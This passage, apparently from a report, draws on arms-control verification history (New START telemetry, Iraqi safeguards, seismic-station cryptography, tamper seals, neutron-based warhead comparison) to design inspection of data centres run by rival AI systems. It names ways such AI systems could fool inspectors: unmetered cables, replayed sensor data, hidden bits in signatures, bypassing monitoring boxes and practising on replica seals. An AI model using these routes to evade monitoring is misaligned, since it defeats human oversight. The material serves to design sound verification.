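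Telemetry from missile tests helped each side check limits on a missile's payload and work out how many warheads it could carry. When the countries negotiated New START in 2010, Russia objected to continuing the telemetry exchange. It was developing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones, so Russia would reveal more. The PIR Center's *Strategic Offensive Arms Control in Russia-U.S. Relations* (2021) recounts that Russian negotiators also saw no value in measures that did not check a specific treaty provision. New START had no payload limit and counted warheads differently. The U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010) accepted that telemetry was "not needed to verify compliance", although both countries kept a limited exchange.

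Under New START, the United States and Russia agreed to exchange telemetry data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year. A country could use "any method of denying access" for launches it did not intend to share, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New START Annex on Telemetry*. The two sides shared data on only one launch each from 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*. The Daily Signal predicted that Russia would choose to share tests of ageing missiles rather than new ones. Whether or not it did, a sample chosen by the inspected party is weak evidence about what that party left out.

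New START also ended the independent count of missiles at the factory gate. It gave every missile a serial number that inspectors could check, but Russia supplied the list, so critics said nobody could be sure that each number belonged to only one missile. American officials replied that 15 years of inspections had given them a reliable baseline, and that Russia was adding only six or seven missiles a year. An inventory of AI chips would need an independent count more than New START did, since one data centre can install thousands of chips in a month.

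Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*), and nothing has replaced it. The United States and Russia can still watch each other's missile tests with their own equipment, but neither has to leave its telemetry readable.

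### A radar in the wrong place

The United States discovered one of the clearest Soviet violations without any inspectors. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space. They admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, which had never operated.

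This case was easy because American analysts could see that the radar was in the wrong place without knowing what it could do. An agreement with rival AI systems could similarly make any large undeclared data centre a violation, whatever its chips were doing. The Congressional Research Service calls such rules "collateral constraints" and gives the example of requiring all restricted weapons to stay at specified sites. Even so, the two governments argued about Krasnoyarsk for six years, and an undeclared data centre could do a great deal in that time.

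### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to place all its nuclear material under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. In practice, IAEA inspectors visited declared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel for the centre's research reactors and found none missing.

In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were secretly developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. They later built a much larger plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Their main method used calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had largely abandoned after the Second World War. Foreign intelligence agencies had not expected anyone to revive them.

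The programme came to light after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and a defector told American officials about the calutrons. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. They later learned that Iraq had also started a crash programme in 1990 to turn its safeguarded reactor fuel into a single weapon. The IAEA visited only every six months, so it might have discovered too late that the fuel was gone.

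The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, but not whether it was complete. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing safeguards agreements. It requires them to declare more of their nuclear activities, including some research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a declared nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there, and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. These powers would have given the inspectors in Iraq access to the other buildings at Tuwaitha. They would have helped less with Tarmiya, because the inspectors would first have needed a reason to look there. The protocol is also voluntary. Iran began applying it in 2016 and stopped in 2021.

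The IAEA had already used trace sampling to check a declaration by North Korea. In 1992 the country said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Chemical evidence from its laboratory pointed to several operations over a longer period, so the declaration had to be wrong. But the samples could not show how much plutonium was undeclared. North Korea refused inspectors access to two sites where they might have found out, and it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

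### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Around the time the convention took effect, the Soviets were greatly expanding their programme, using as cover a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat that eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

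In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not convince everyone. The case that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme grew stronger in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the programme, moved to the United States in 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme that year. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a study showing that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

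Inspection would have been difficult even if the convention had provided for it. Daley cites Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who point out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Talks on an inspection system failed in 2001, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets and export controls. Daley places AI computing somewhere between biotechnology and missile silos. A large training cluster is easier to find than a biological laboratory but, unlike a missile silo, can do both permitted and prohibited work.

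UN inspectors in Iraq had more success in the 1990s by following supplies. They found that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, much more than its hospitals needed, and that Iraq could not explain where they had gone. The inspectors could see this discrepancy without having to tell a harmless fermenter from a military one. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, and it disclosed more the following month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors could similarly compare chip deliveries with declared uses, provided that humans control the supply.

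### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under a Security Council resolution that let them go anywhere without notice. By March 2003 the UN team had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found no banned stockpiles, but it discovered missiles that exceeded the permitted range and began supervising their destruction. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. He said that aluminium tubes which American officials linked to uranium enrichment were probably for rockets, and that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were fakes.

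The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

Intelligence agencies, not the inspectors, had raised the false alarm. They relied on weak sources and remembered how much they had missed before 1991. One source, a defector code-named Curveball, invented an account of mobile biological laboratories. Defectors had revealed the truth about the Soviet programme, but they can also lie, and neither the American nor the British government had a reliable way to check his story.

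Iraq also contributed to the mistake. In 1991 it secretly destroyed many of its weapons and kept poor records, so years later it could not prove what it had destroyed. Saddam Hussein also had a reason not to look completely disarmed, because he wanted to deter Iran. Rival AI systems could have the same trouble if they trained a prohibited model and then deleted it without witnesses. They might be telling the truth, but an empty disk would not prove that no other copy existed. An agreement would need a way for parties to confess a violation and correct it under supervision.

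### What 99 inspection mechanisms have in common

In April 2026 more than 20 teams spent two days analysing a database of arms-control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, one of the teams, Leklem and Maheshwari, compared 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

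In the treaties studied, the number of parties was closely linked to who did the inspecting. In agreements between two parties, the parties themselves carried out 95% of the verification mechanisms. In agreements with more members, international institutions carried out 47%. Those institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. All ten clauses that protected satellites and other national technical means from interference were in two-party treaties.

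Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used the same data in *Who Watches?* and gave some of the counts behind the percentages. Countries inspected each other in 58 of 61 two-party mechanisms. Institutions ran 9 of the 13 mechanisms for investigating suspected violations, but only 21% of all mechanisms. Leklem and Maheshwari add that countries tend not to request such investigations when a suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose that an unusual pattern of computing automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to make an accusation.

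By this pattern, humans and rival AI systems would inspect each other. But many of the 58 mechanisms come from a series of American and Soviet treaties whose negotiators reused earlier provisions, so they are not all independent decisions. The data also cover only what treaties permit, so they cannot show which mechanisms caught anyone. Some categories are very small, and the two teams disagree on the number of treaties, counting 33 and 31. The findings are useful as a description of past practice, but they are little evidence of what works.

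Other teams examined the database more broadly. Tefera, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements had no oversight. Countries signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026) scored verification from 0 to 100, giving START I 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. They chose the weights themselves, so the decimals suggest more precision than the scores have. They attribute the high scores to the United States and the Soviet Union having equal incentives to demand strict checks and equal ability to insist on them, which might not be true of humans and rival AI systems.

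Strict inspection does not seem to have discouraged countries from ratifying treaties they had signed. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms and the share of signatories that failed to ratify. But this finding does not cover countries that refused to sign because of the inspections, or treaties that negotiators never completed.

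*Who Watches the Watchers?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the power to challenge an inspector's finding has not kept pace with the power to monitor. An honest group of AI systems would care a great deal about this gap, because it could need to answer a false accusation.

### How much verification is adequate

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and never reached an agreement. The treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

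Daley uses this dispute to explain an argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Technical evidence can narrow the range of reasonable answers, but how much risk to accept, and therefore what verification is "adequate", is a political judgement.

Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, one of them was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would catch the test 6% of the time, and seven would catch it 14%. With the 9% threshold from the earlier example, seven inspections would be enough and three would not. If the penalty were twice as large, the threshold would fall to about 5%, and three inspections would be enough. A seismologist could estimate the number of suspicious tremors but could not say how harshly Washington would respond to a secret test, or how much Moscow would gain from one.

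Both sides of the domestic debate also used uncertainty to support their case. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that would make this easy and argued that any remaining risk was too great. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and the consequences for a country that got caught. Both sides made technical claims, but their standards for an acceptable treaty did not come from the science alone.

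American verification standards continued to change with the politics. In the 1970s officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations. The Congressional Research Service found little practical difference between the two standards when officials defended treaties before the Senate. Paul Nitze, one of the negotiators, promised senators "high confidence, not perfect confidence". In 2002 the Bush administration signed a treaty with Russia on nuclear warheads that had no verification provisions. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said neither country had any interest in evading it. But when the Secretary of State reports to Congress on whether an agreement is verifiable, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to assume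 that the other side could use any concealment the agreement does not expressly prohibit.

Daley argues that this political judgement and the fear of spying feed each other. A country worried about espionage limits what inspectors can see. This leaves more doubt about compliance, which critics in the other country use to demand more assurance. That assurance requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

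New START suggests that this process can also run in reverse. After 15 years of inspections, the United States knew Russia's missile force well enough to accept fewer checks. But the arsenal changed slowly, and that confidence developed during a period of better relations. The same confidence may be much harder to build with AI systems whose abilities change every few months.

Daley intends his remedies to slow the cycle, since he does not think they can end it. Besides keeping the answer about compliance separate from other information, he wants the two sides to test claims about cheating before political positions harden. Investigators would agree in advance on the threats to examine, disclose their funding and have others repeat their tests. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the sensitive details and publish its conclusions with uncertainty ranges, without explaining how to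 cheat. Any later demand for more access would then need tested evidence.

He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before countries signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. An AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles, and he suggests starting with unofficial exercises. He also wants monitoring during training runs, a fast process for investigating suspicions, and penalties that increase in steps. These proposals are sensible but untested. Another problem is that rival AI systems on a joint panel might understand the tests better than the human members.

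### Cases that nobody knows about

The known cases are a biased sample. The world learned about Iraq's calutrons because Iraq lost a war, and about the full scale of Biopreparat as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Without Iraq's defeat, Tuwaitha might still count as a site where inspectors found nothing wrong. Some country may have cheated on another treaty and never been caught. Successful deterrence is also hard to see, because a government that considers cheating and decides against it rarely says so.

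The treaty record is also a selective sample, because governments tend to sign agreements they think they can check. The 1963 test ban, for example, left out underground tests. The good record at Votkinsk is therefore better evidence about monitoring large missiles leaving a single factory than about monitoring activities that negotiators considered too difficult to include.

In all of these cases the inspected party was made up of people, and every treaty so far has operated with the possibility that an insider would talk. Biopreparat needed tens of thousands of people to keep its secret, and two who left did more to expose it than 17 years of foreign suspicion. Iraqi officials gave inconsistent answers and kept documents they should have destroyed. Some members of a group of AI systems might inform on the others, but copies of one model might all have the same reasons to stay silent.

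## Sensors on the other side's territory: direct links and signed data

Without informants, inspectors would have to rely more on instruments. The most useful instruments would sit inside the AI systems' buildings, where the systems control the wiring, network and doors. Engineers have worked on versions of this problem for more than half a century, first for a ban on nuclear tests and later for nuclear fuel plants and warheads.

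### One reading, from the cable to the screen

In the running example, inspectors have installed a power meter in hall 3. At 02:00 on 1 March the hall draws 20 megawatts. A coil around the supply cable produces a small voltage in proportion to the current, and a circuit turns that voltage into a number. A small computer averages the numbers over a minute and attaches the time. The result travels over a network to the inspectors' office, where a server stores it until an analyst views it on a screen.

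The reading could go wrong at any of these stages.

| Stage | What could go wrong | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings of the sensor | Some of the hall's power arrives through a cable that has no meter | Inspections of the wiring, and other sensors that ought to agree |
| Sensor | Someone replaces the coil or changes its calibration | A sealed enclosure, and surprise tests with a known current |
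| Processing | The AI systems' computer turns 20 megawatts into 12 | A direct link to the sensor, or a signature added inside the enclosure |
| Transit | Someone alters, delays or drops the message | A signature that covers the time and a serial number |
| Storage | Someone edits an old record | Hash-chained records, with copies on both sides |
| Inspectors' own computers | An intruder changes what the analyst sees | Separate copies on separate machines |

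Cryptography helps most with protecting sensor data in transit and storage. It cannot show that a sensor's coil is around the right cable, so someone has to inspect it in person.

### Simmons's seismic station

A ban on all nuclear tests would need seismometers inside the countries that signed it, because the tremor from a small explosion fades with distance. American designers planned to put the instruments in a steel tube, lower it into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, the package was so solid that the seismometers would probably detect any tampering.

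The data, about 100 million bits a day, still had to cross the territory of the country under inspection. Gustavus Simmons, who led work on cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, set out his solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He called the country under inspection the host and the country receiving the data the monitor. The monitor needs to know that nobody has altered the data. The host needs to read everything that leaves, in case the station is also being used for spying. A third party, such as the United Nations, must be able to judge a dispute between them.

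Suppose the station encrypts its readings with a key that only the station and the monitor hold. Each reading is 48 bits long, and the station adds 16 zeros before encrypting it. There are 2⁶⁴ possible encrypted messages, but only 2⁴⁸ of them decrypt to something that ends in 16 zeros. A host that substitutes a message at random therefore has one chance in 65,536 of fooling the monitor. But the host sees only scrambled data leaving its territory, so it cannot tell whether the data describe earthquakes or its own military communications.

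The monitor could give the host the key after each transmission. Simmons (1985) points out in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the host would then have to trust the monitor until the key arrives, by which time a long message might already have carried secrets out. The host cannot have the key in advance, because with this type of encryption anyone who can read the messages can also forge them.

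A second approach leaves the readings in plain text and adds a short code, which the station calculates from the reading and a secret key it shares with the monitor. The host can now read the data, and the monitor can check the code. But if the monitor accuses the host of a secret test and produces a record with a correct code, the host can claim that the monitor forged it. The monitor has the key, so it could have done this, and the third party cannot tell who is lying.

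Public-key signatures, like those from the meter in hall 3, satisfy all three, because someone with only the public key can check a signature but cannot make one. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes a version in which the station sends the same signed data to both countries and perhaps to a United Nations site. The host can read the data but cannot forge them, and the monitor can no longer invent a record. Humans and rival AI systems might not agree on a judge in advance, but with public keys they could choose one later who could still check the old records.

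The host could still disown a damning record by claiming that the official responsible for the key had defected and forged the signature. Anderson explains that the designers therefore wanted the package to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official would have a copy.

Each side would also suspect equipment that the other had built. One proposal was for the builder to supply several identical devices and let the other side take some of them apart. If the builder supplies 20, and the other side dismantles 19 at random and installs the last one underground, a single doctored device has a 5% chance of being installed. If the builder doctors two, the other side will dismantle at least one of them and discover the tampering, provided its inspectors can recognise a doctored device.

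The 1988 design goes further by linking two or more authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it supplied. In the running example, humans and AI systems could each install a signing unit behind the same meter, and a reading would count only if it had both signatures, so neither side could forge one alone. If the AI systems published their own signing key to cast doubt on old records, the human signatures would still authenticate those records. Simmons concluded that a "complete technical solution" existed, but he assumed that the sensors worked and that the only way to cheat was to manipulate the data.

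### Messages hidden in signatures

Simmons had also found a way for a station to spy on its host while the host read every message. With many signature schemes, the signing device picks a new random number each time, so one reading can have a vast number of valid signatures. If the device's builder secretly controls that choice, it can use it to encode a hidden message. The host can check only that the reading is correct and the signature is valid, and both checks pass. In the two schemes that Simmons analysed, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

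Anderson connects the discovery to a Carter administration plan to move 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos, so that the Soviet Union would not know which silos to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would report whether the silo held a missile. Each report needed only one signed bit, full or empty, and the Soviets could count the missiles without locating them. But ten hidden bits can identify one silo among a thousand, so doctored sensors could have revealed where every missile was. The two countries never used the scheme.

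A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message prevents a device from hiding data in its choice of signature. AI systems would have good reason to insist on such a scheme. A meter that sent one signature a minute, with ten hidden bits in each, would leak 1,800 bytes a day. Leaking a one-terabyte model at that rate would take more than a million years, but leaking a password or a list of idle halls would take less than a day.

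Signature schemes can also fail outright. In the week after Simmons presented his paper, the mathematician John Pollard broke one of the two schemes in it. Pollard made his result public, but rival AI systems that found a similar weakness in the inspectors' signatures would gain more by keeping it secret.

### Copying the operator's signal

Nuclear inspectors usually bring their own instruments. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement calls for "independent measurements and observations". When the IAEA shares cameras or detectors with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, each body must still be able to reach its own conclusions. According to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, inspectors may sometimes have reason to use the facility operator's instruments as well. The IAEA then generally wants its copy of the signal split off before the operator's equipment can change it.

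A direct link, which nuclear inspectors call branching, gives them their own copy of the data from an operator's instrument. The Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS), which Sandia developed with the European Commission, is a small box that sits on the cable between the instrument and the operator's computer. It copies the data passing in both directions, adds a time and a packet number, signs the result and sends it to the inspectors. *Prototype Hardware and Software for the Secure Branching of Facility Instrumentation* (Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, 2014) recommends "blindly copying data bits as close as possible to the data source". A box that does not interpret the data has fewer opportunities to introduce errors.

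*Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, lists what each side required. Inspectors wanted an exact and complete copy of the data that nobody could alter, with enough context to interpret it. The operator wanted a guarantee that the box could not disturb the plant, even if the box lost power, and that inspectors could not use it to send signals into the plant. The operator also wanted to be able to bypass the box at any time, for any reason. A fuel company might need to do that during a breakdown, but rival AI systems could also do it to hide something. Inspectors would notice the gap in the data, but this would help only if the agreement treated an unexplained gap as a possible violation.

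The box also encrypts the inspectors' copy to protect it from eavesdroppers. The operator therefore cannot read what leaves the box, which was Simmons's first difficulty. A company that trusts Euratom may accept this, especially since it already has the original data. AI systems facing human inspectors would probably want the copy signed but not encrypted, at least until they had read it.

The laboratory tests revealed another conflict between the two lists. The clocks in the box and the instrument drift slightly, so the box could in theory misread a bit and turn a P in a barcode into a Q. Ordinary computers fix such errors by having the data resent, but the box cannot do this because it may not interfere with the line. The engineers tried for months to produce this error without success, but it still matters because an inspector could mistake a misread barcode for a falsified one.

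The field trial took place at the Westinghouse fuel plant at Springfields in England. At a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride entered and left, one box copied data from a barcode scanner and another from a scale. *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* (Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, 2017) reports that over nine months the boxes recorded 698 barcode events and 663 weight events, all of which matched the operator's records. Euratom called the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not disturbed the plant.

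The trial is good evidence that the copying works when the operator cooperates. However, 1,361 events without an error are still consistent with a true error rate of about 0.2%. At that rate, a meter reporting every minute would produce about three bad readings a day. The trial also did not test resistance to cheating, since the operator had no reason to cheat and the results were checked against its own records.

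The position of the second box was also a weakness. The operator and the researchers had agreed to put it after the scale's control unit, which received weights continuously but passed one on only when the plant's system requested it. If the plant had weighed a cylinder without requesting the result, the box would have copied nothing. At a data centre, a link installed after the AI systems' own power-management computer could miss readings in the same way.

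Inspectors with accurate copies could follow the barcodes over time and work out how long each cylinder stayed, how much material it gained or lost, and roughly how much uranium the plant processed. The researchers expected operators to consider some of this information sensitive.

### Seals and chained records

A signing key is only as safe as the box that holds it. The IAEA's traditional metal seal closes a wire loop with a cap about the size of a coin. Technicians record the unique scratches inside the cap before use, and inspectors later cut the seal off and send it back for comparison. Newer seals shine light through a loop of optical fibre and record when anyone opens it. Both types are tamper-evident, meaning they can show that someone opened a box but do not keep anyone out.

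How reliable seals are depends on who is attacking them. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Roger Johnston tested more than 200 kinds of seal and found a way to defeat every one, usually within minutes and with simple tools. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, by professional testers of security equipment, reports that many physical security measures only look protective, including some in nuclear safeguards. It adds that looking strong can still deter an attacker for a while. That seems less likely if the attacker can practise, and Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that an inspected party can rehearse in secret on replicas. He treats seals as one layer of defence and assumes that cameras, other sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously.

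Some enclosures erase their keys when anyone breaks in. Anderson describes how much care this takes in devices that control American nuclear weapons. In tests of one device, the charge meant to destroy the chip left fragments a millimetre across, any of which might have held a key. The engineers rewrote the software to split each key in two and store the parts more than a millimetre apart.

Inspectors can use a hash chain to detect changes to stored records. Each new record includes the hash of the one before it, so the hash for 2 March covers that day's reading and the hash for 1 March, which in turn covers 28 February. If someone changes the 28 February reading in June, every later hash changes too. An inspector who noted the latest hash in May can detect the alteration without having kept any of the readings. But a party that controls the whole archive can rebuild the whole chain, so copies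 of the latest hash must regularly be stored outside that party's control.

### The test-ban network

The largest system of this kind monitors for nuclear explosions. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but most of its 337 planned stations and laboratories are operating. While countries were negotiating the treaty, Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key signatures at every critical station. The signatures suited a network with many members because every country could check the same data without sharing a secret.

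*Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a demonstration in which a station that samples the air for radioactive particles signed its data, checked that commands had come from the data centre, and changed its own keys when told to. Signed commands matter because a false order to recalibrate a sensor could corrupt every later reading, even though the signatures on those readings would still be valid.

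Besides signatures, the network relies on overlapping coverage. *Putting the CTBT into practice* points out that many stations cover the same areas. A country that wanted to hide an explosion would have to make its own station's data agree with readings from stations in other countries. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests without a station in the country. However, the data come together at one centre in Vienna, which the designers' early security review, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996), identified as a potential single point of failure.

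Signing a station's data does not ensure that the station keeps transmitting. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian missile test site killed several people and released radiation. Within days, four Russian stations that monitor airborne radioactivity stopped sending data. Their operators reported communication problems, and a Russian official said that sharing the data was voluntary. Two of the stations were transmitting again within two weeks. Outsiders could not establish whether someone had switched the stations off. A data-centre agreement could avoid some of this dispute by stating in advance how long a sensor may go without transmitting before inspectors have a right to visit.

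### Comparing warheads without looking inside

A host may be willing to send seismic data abroad, but it will not send measurements that reveal how its warheads work. One compromise is to let the host read the data before releasing it. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe the Red Box, a device for monitoring warheads that signs each measurement before the host reviews it and forwards it to the monitor. The host can withhold a measurement but cannot alter it without making the signature invalid.

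If the measurement is secret, inspectors need an information barrier, a sealed device that measures an object, compares the result with a stored standard and shows only a green or a red light. The host has to be sure that nothing else gets out, and the inspectors have to be sure that green means a match. The inspectors would like to take the device home afterwards and examine it, but by then it may contain secrets, so the host will refuse. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 without using one in a real inspection.

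In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to make the comparison without recording the secret. They based it on zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Inspectors fire neutrons through a warhead at a set of detectors. Thicker parts block more neutrons, so the pattern on the detectors would normally reveal the design. To hide it, the host preloads the detectors with the opposite pattern.

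Suppose that a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way. Behind a thick part of a genuine warhead it would count 300, and behind a thin part 700. The host secretly preloads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 300. After the measurement both show about 1,000, and so does every other detector. If a fake let 450 neutrons through its thick part, the first detector would show 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about 32 either way, so a difference of 150 would be hard to explain as chance. (The preloaded counts must vary randomly in the same way, or the amount of variation would itself reveal something.)

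A host with a fake warhead could try to preload the detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes behind the object under test and which goes behind a reference warhead. If the host has tailored one set to the fake, that set has a 50% chance of ending up behind the reference and giving the wrong result. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3%. The inspectors still need a reference they believe is genuine, perhaps one they picked at random from a deployed missile.

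Glaser and his colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested it physically. They arranged small cubes of aluminium and steel in different patterns and fired high-energy neutrons through them. Their detectors held tiny droplets of liquid in a gel, and a neutron could make a droplet boil into a visible bubble. This removed the need for electronics, one place where someone could hide a trick. Matching arrangements gave the uniform result that the theory predicted, and different arrangements stood out.

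The experiment showed that the method can work on simple objects, but nobody has published a test on a real warhead. Even an honest mistake that causes a mismatch would reveal part of the pattern that the host wanted to hide.

Applying the idea to a data centre would face the same problem as the neutron benchmark for the SS-25, because AI systems can change how their work looks and there is no agreed standard of comparison for self-improvement. Zero-knowledge methods may be better suited to the narrower question of whether two computations match.

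### Electronics that neither side trusts

Philippe and his colleagues avoided electronics because rival states have struggled to trust the same chip. Cankaya writes that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and have failed with anything beyond very minimal chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

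A manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its visible layout. Researchers have done it by altering the trace elements that give parts of the silicon their electrical properties. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that a microscope can reveal such changes, so Cankaya may be too pessimistic in calling them nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. But the examiner has to strip the chip down layer by layer, which destroys it, and the result can't show for certain whether any other chip has been sabotaged.

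In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Glaser described an information barrier built around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. The chip has only about 3,500 transistors, which enthusiasts have mapped from photographs. A chip made in the 1970s is unlikely to contain a back door designed for a warhead inspection decades later. The 6502 is fast enough for a simple radiation measurement, but it performs about a million steps a second, while a single cable in an AI data centre can carry hundreds of billions of bits a second.

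Cankaya proposes that each side run its own computers on the same data and compare the answers, instead of sharing chips. The only shared parts would be simple ones that both sides could examine, such as the glass splitters that copy light from a fibre. He would treat any chip as untrustworthy unless the party relying on it had made it at home.

In the running example, the AI systems have no chip factories and get all their processors from humans, so by Cankaya's standard they could not fully trust even their own computers. Humans would have factories but might depend on AI tools to design and check the chips. If those tools were related to the inspected AI systems, or open to their influence, humans could place less trust in the chips they made themselves. Neither problem rules out an agreement, but both sides would have to accept more uncertainty about their own equipment than the United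 States and the Soviet Union did.

### A valid signature on a misleading measurement

Suppose that the meter in hall 3 is accurate, nobody has opened its enclosure, its key is safe, every record has a valid signature, and the chain of records is unbroken. The hall also receives 3 megawatts through a second cable that the inspectors have never seen, so their estimate of its power use is wrong even though every reading is true. Stronger cryptography would not help, because a signature proves which device produced a reading, not that the device measured all the power entering the hall. Similarly, a camera facing a photograph of an idle hall would produce correctly signed images that mislead the inspectors.

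Inspectors can look for such errors by comparing measurements that the inspected party would have to falsify separately. In the running example, humans supply the electricity, so they can measure it on their own side of the fence. Suppose 32 megawatts enter the site, the meters inside account for 28, and normal losses account for 1. That leaves 3 megawatts unaccounted for, enough to run 2,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling.

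The comparison fails if the AI systems have a hidden generator. Inspectors might then look for its fuel deliveries or its heat, which a satellite could detect. Numerical tests can sometimes expose staged or replayed data, but they cannot find a cable that no sensor measures.

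## Statistical tests: detecting false data and reading clean results

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016) recount in *Dynamic Watermarking* that the worm recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings before each attack. It then replayed these real but outdated readings in a loop while it damaged the centrifuges.

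If the meter in hall 3 signs the time along with each reading, nobody can pass off an old message as a new one. But someone could still feed an old signal into the meter before it signs. Inspectors would then have to detect the fraud from the readings themselves.

### Readings that should agree

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data hall leaves it as heat. Suppose the power meter in hall 3 reads 12 megawatts, while other sensors show 480 litres of cooling water flowing through the hall each second and coming out 10°C warmer. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so by those readings the water carries away about 20 megawatts, and at least one reading must be wrong. Someone who falsified the power reading would also have to falsify the flow or the temperature to match, and keep all the false figures consistent from minute to minute.

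Inspectors can compare both measurements with the declared computation. If the records show 8,000 chips running at 1.5 kilowatts each, the hall should draw 12 megawatts. The warm water suggests that the hall holds more chips than the records show. Network traffic gives a rough idea of the kind of work. Chips that train one large model together exchange large updates at regular intervals, while chips that answer separate users' questions usually send each other less. If a hall declared as answering questions showed heavy, synchronised bursts of traffic, the AI systems would have to explain them.

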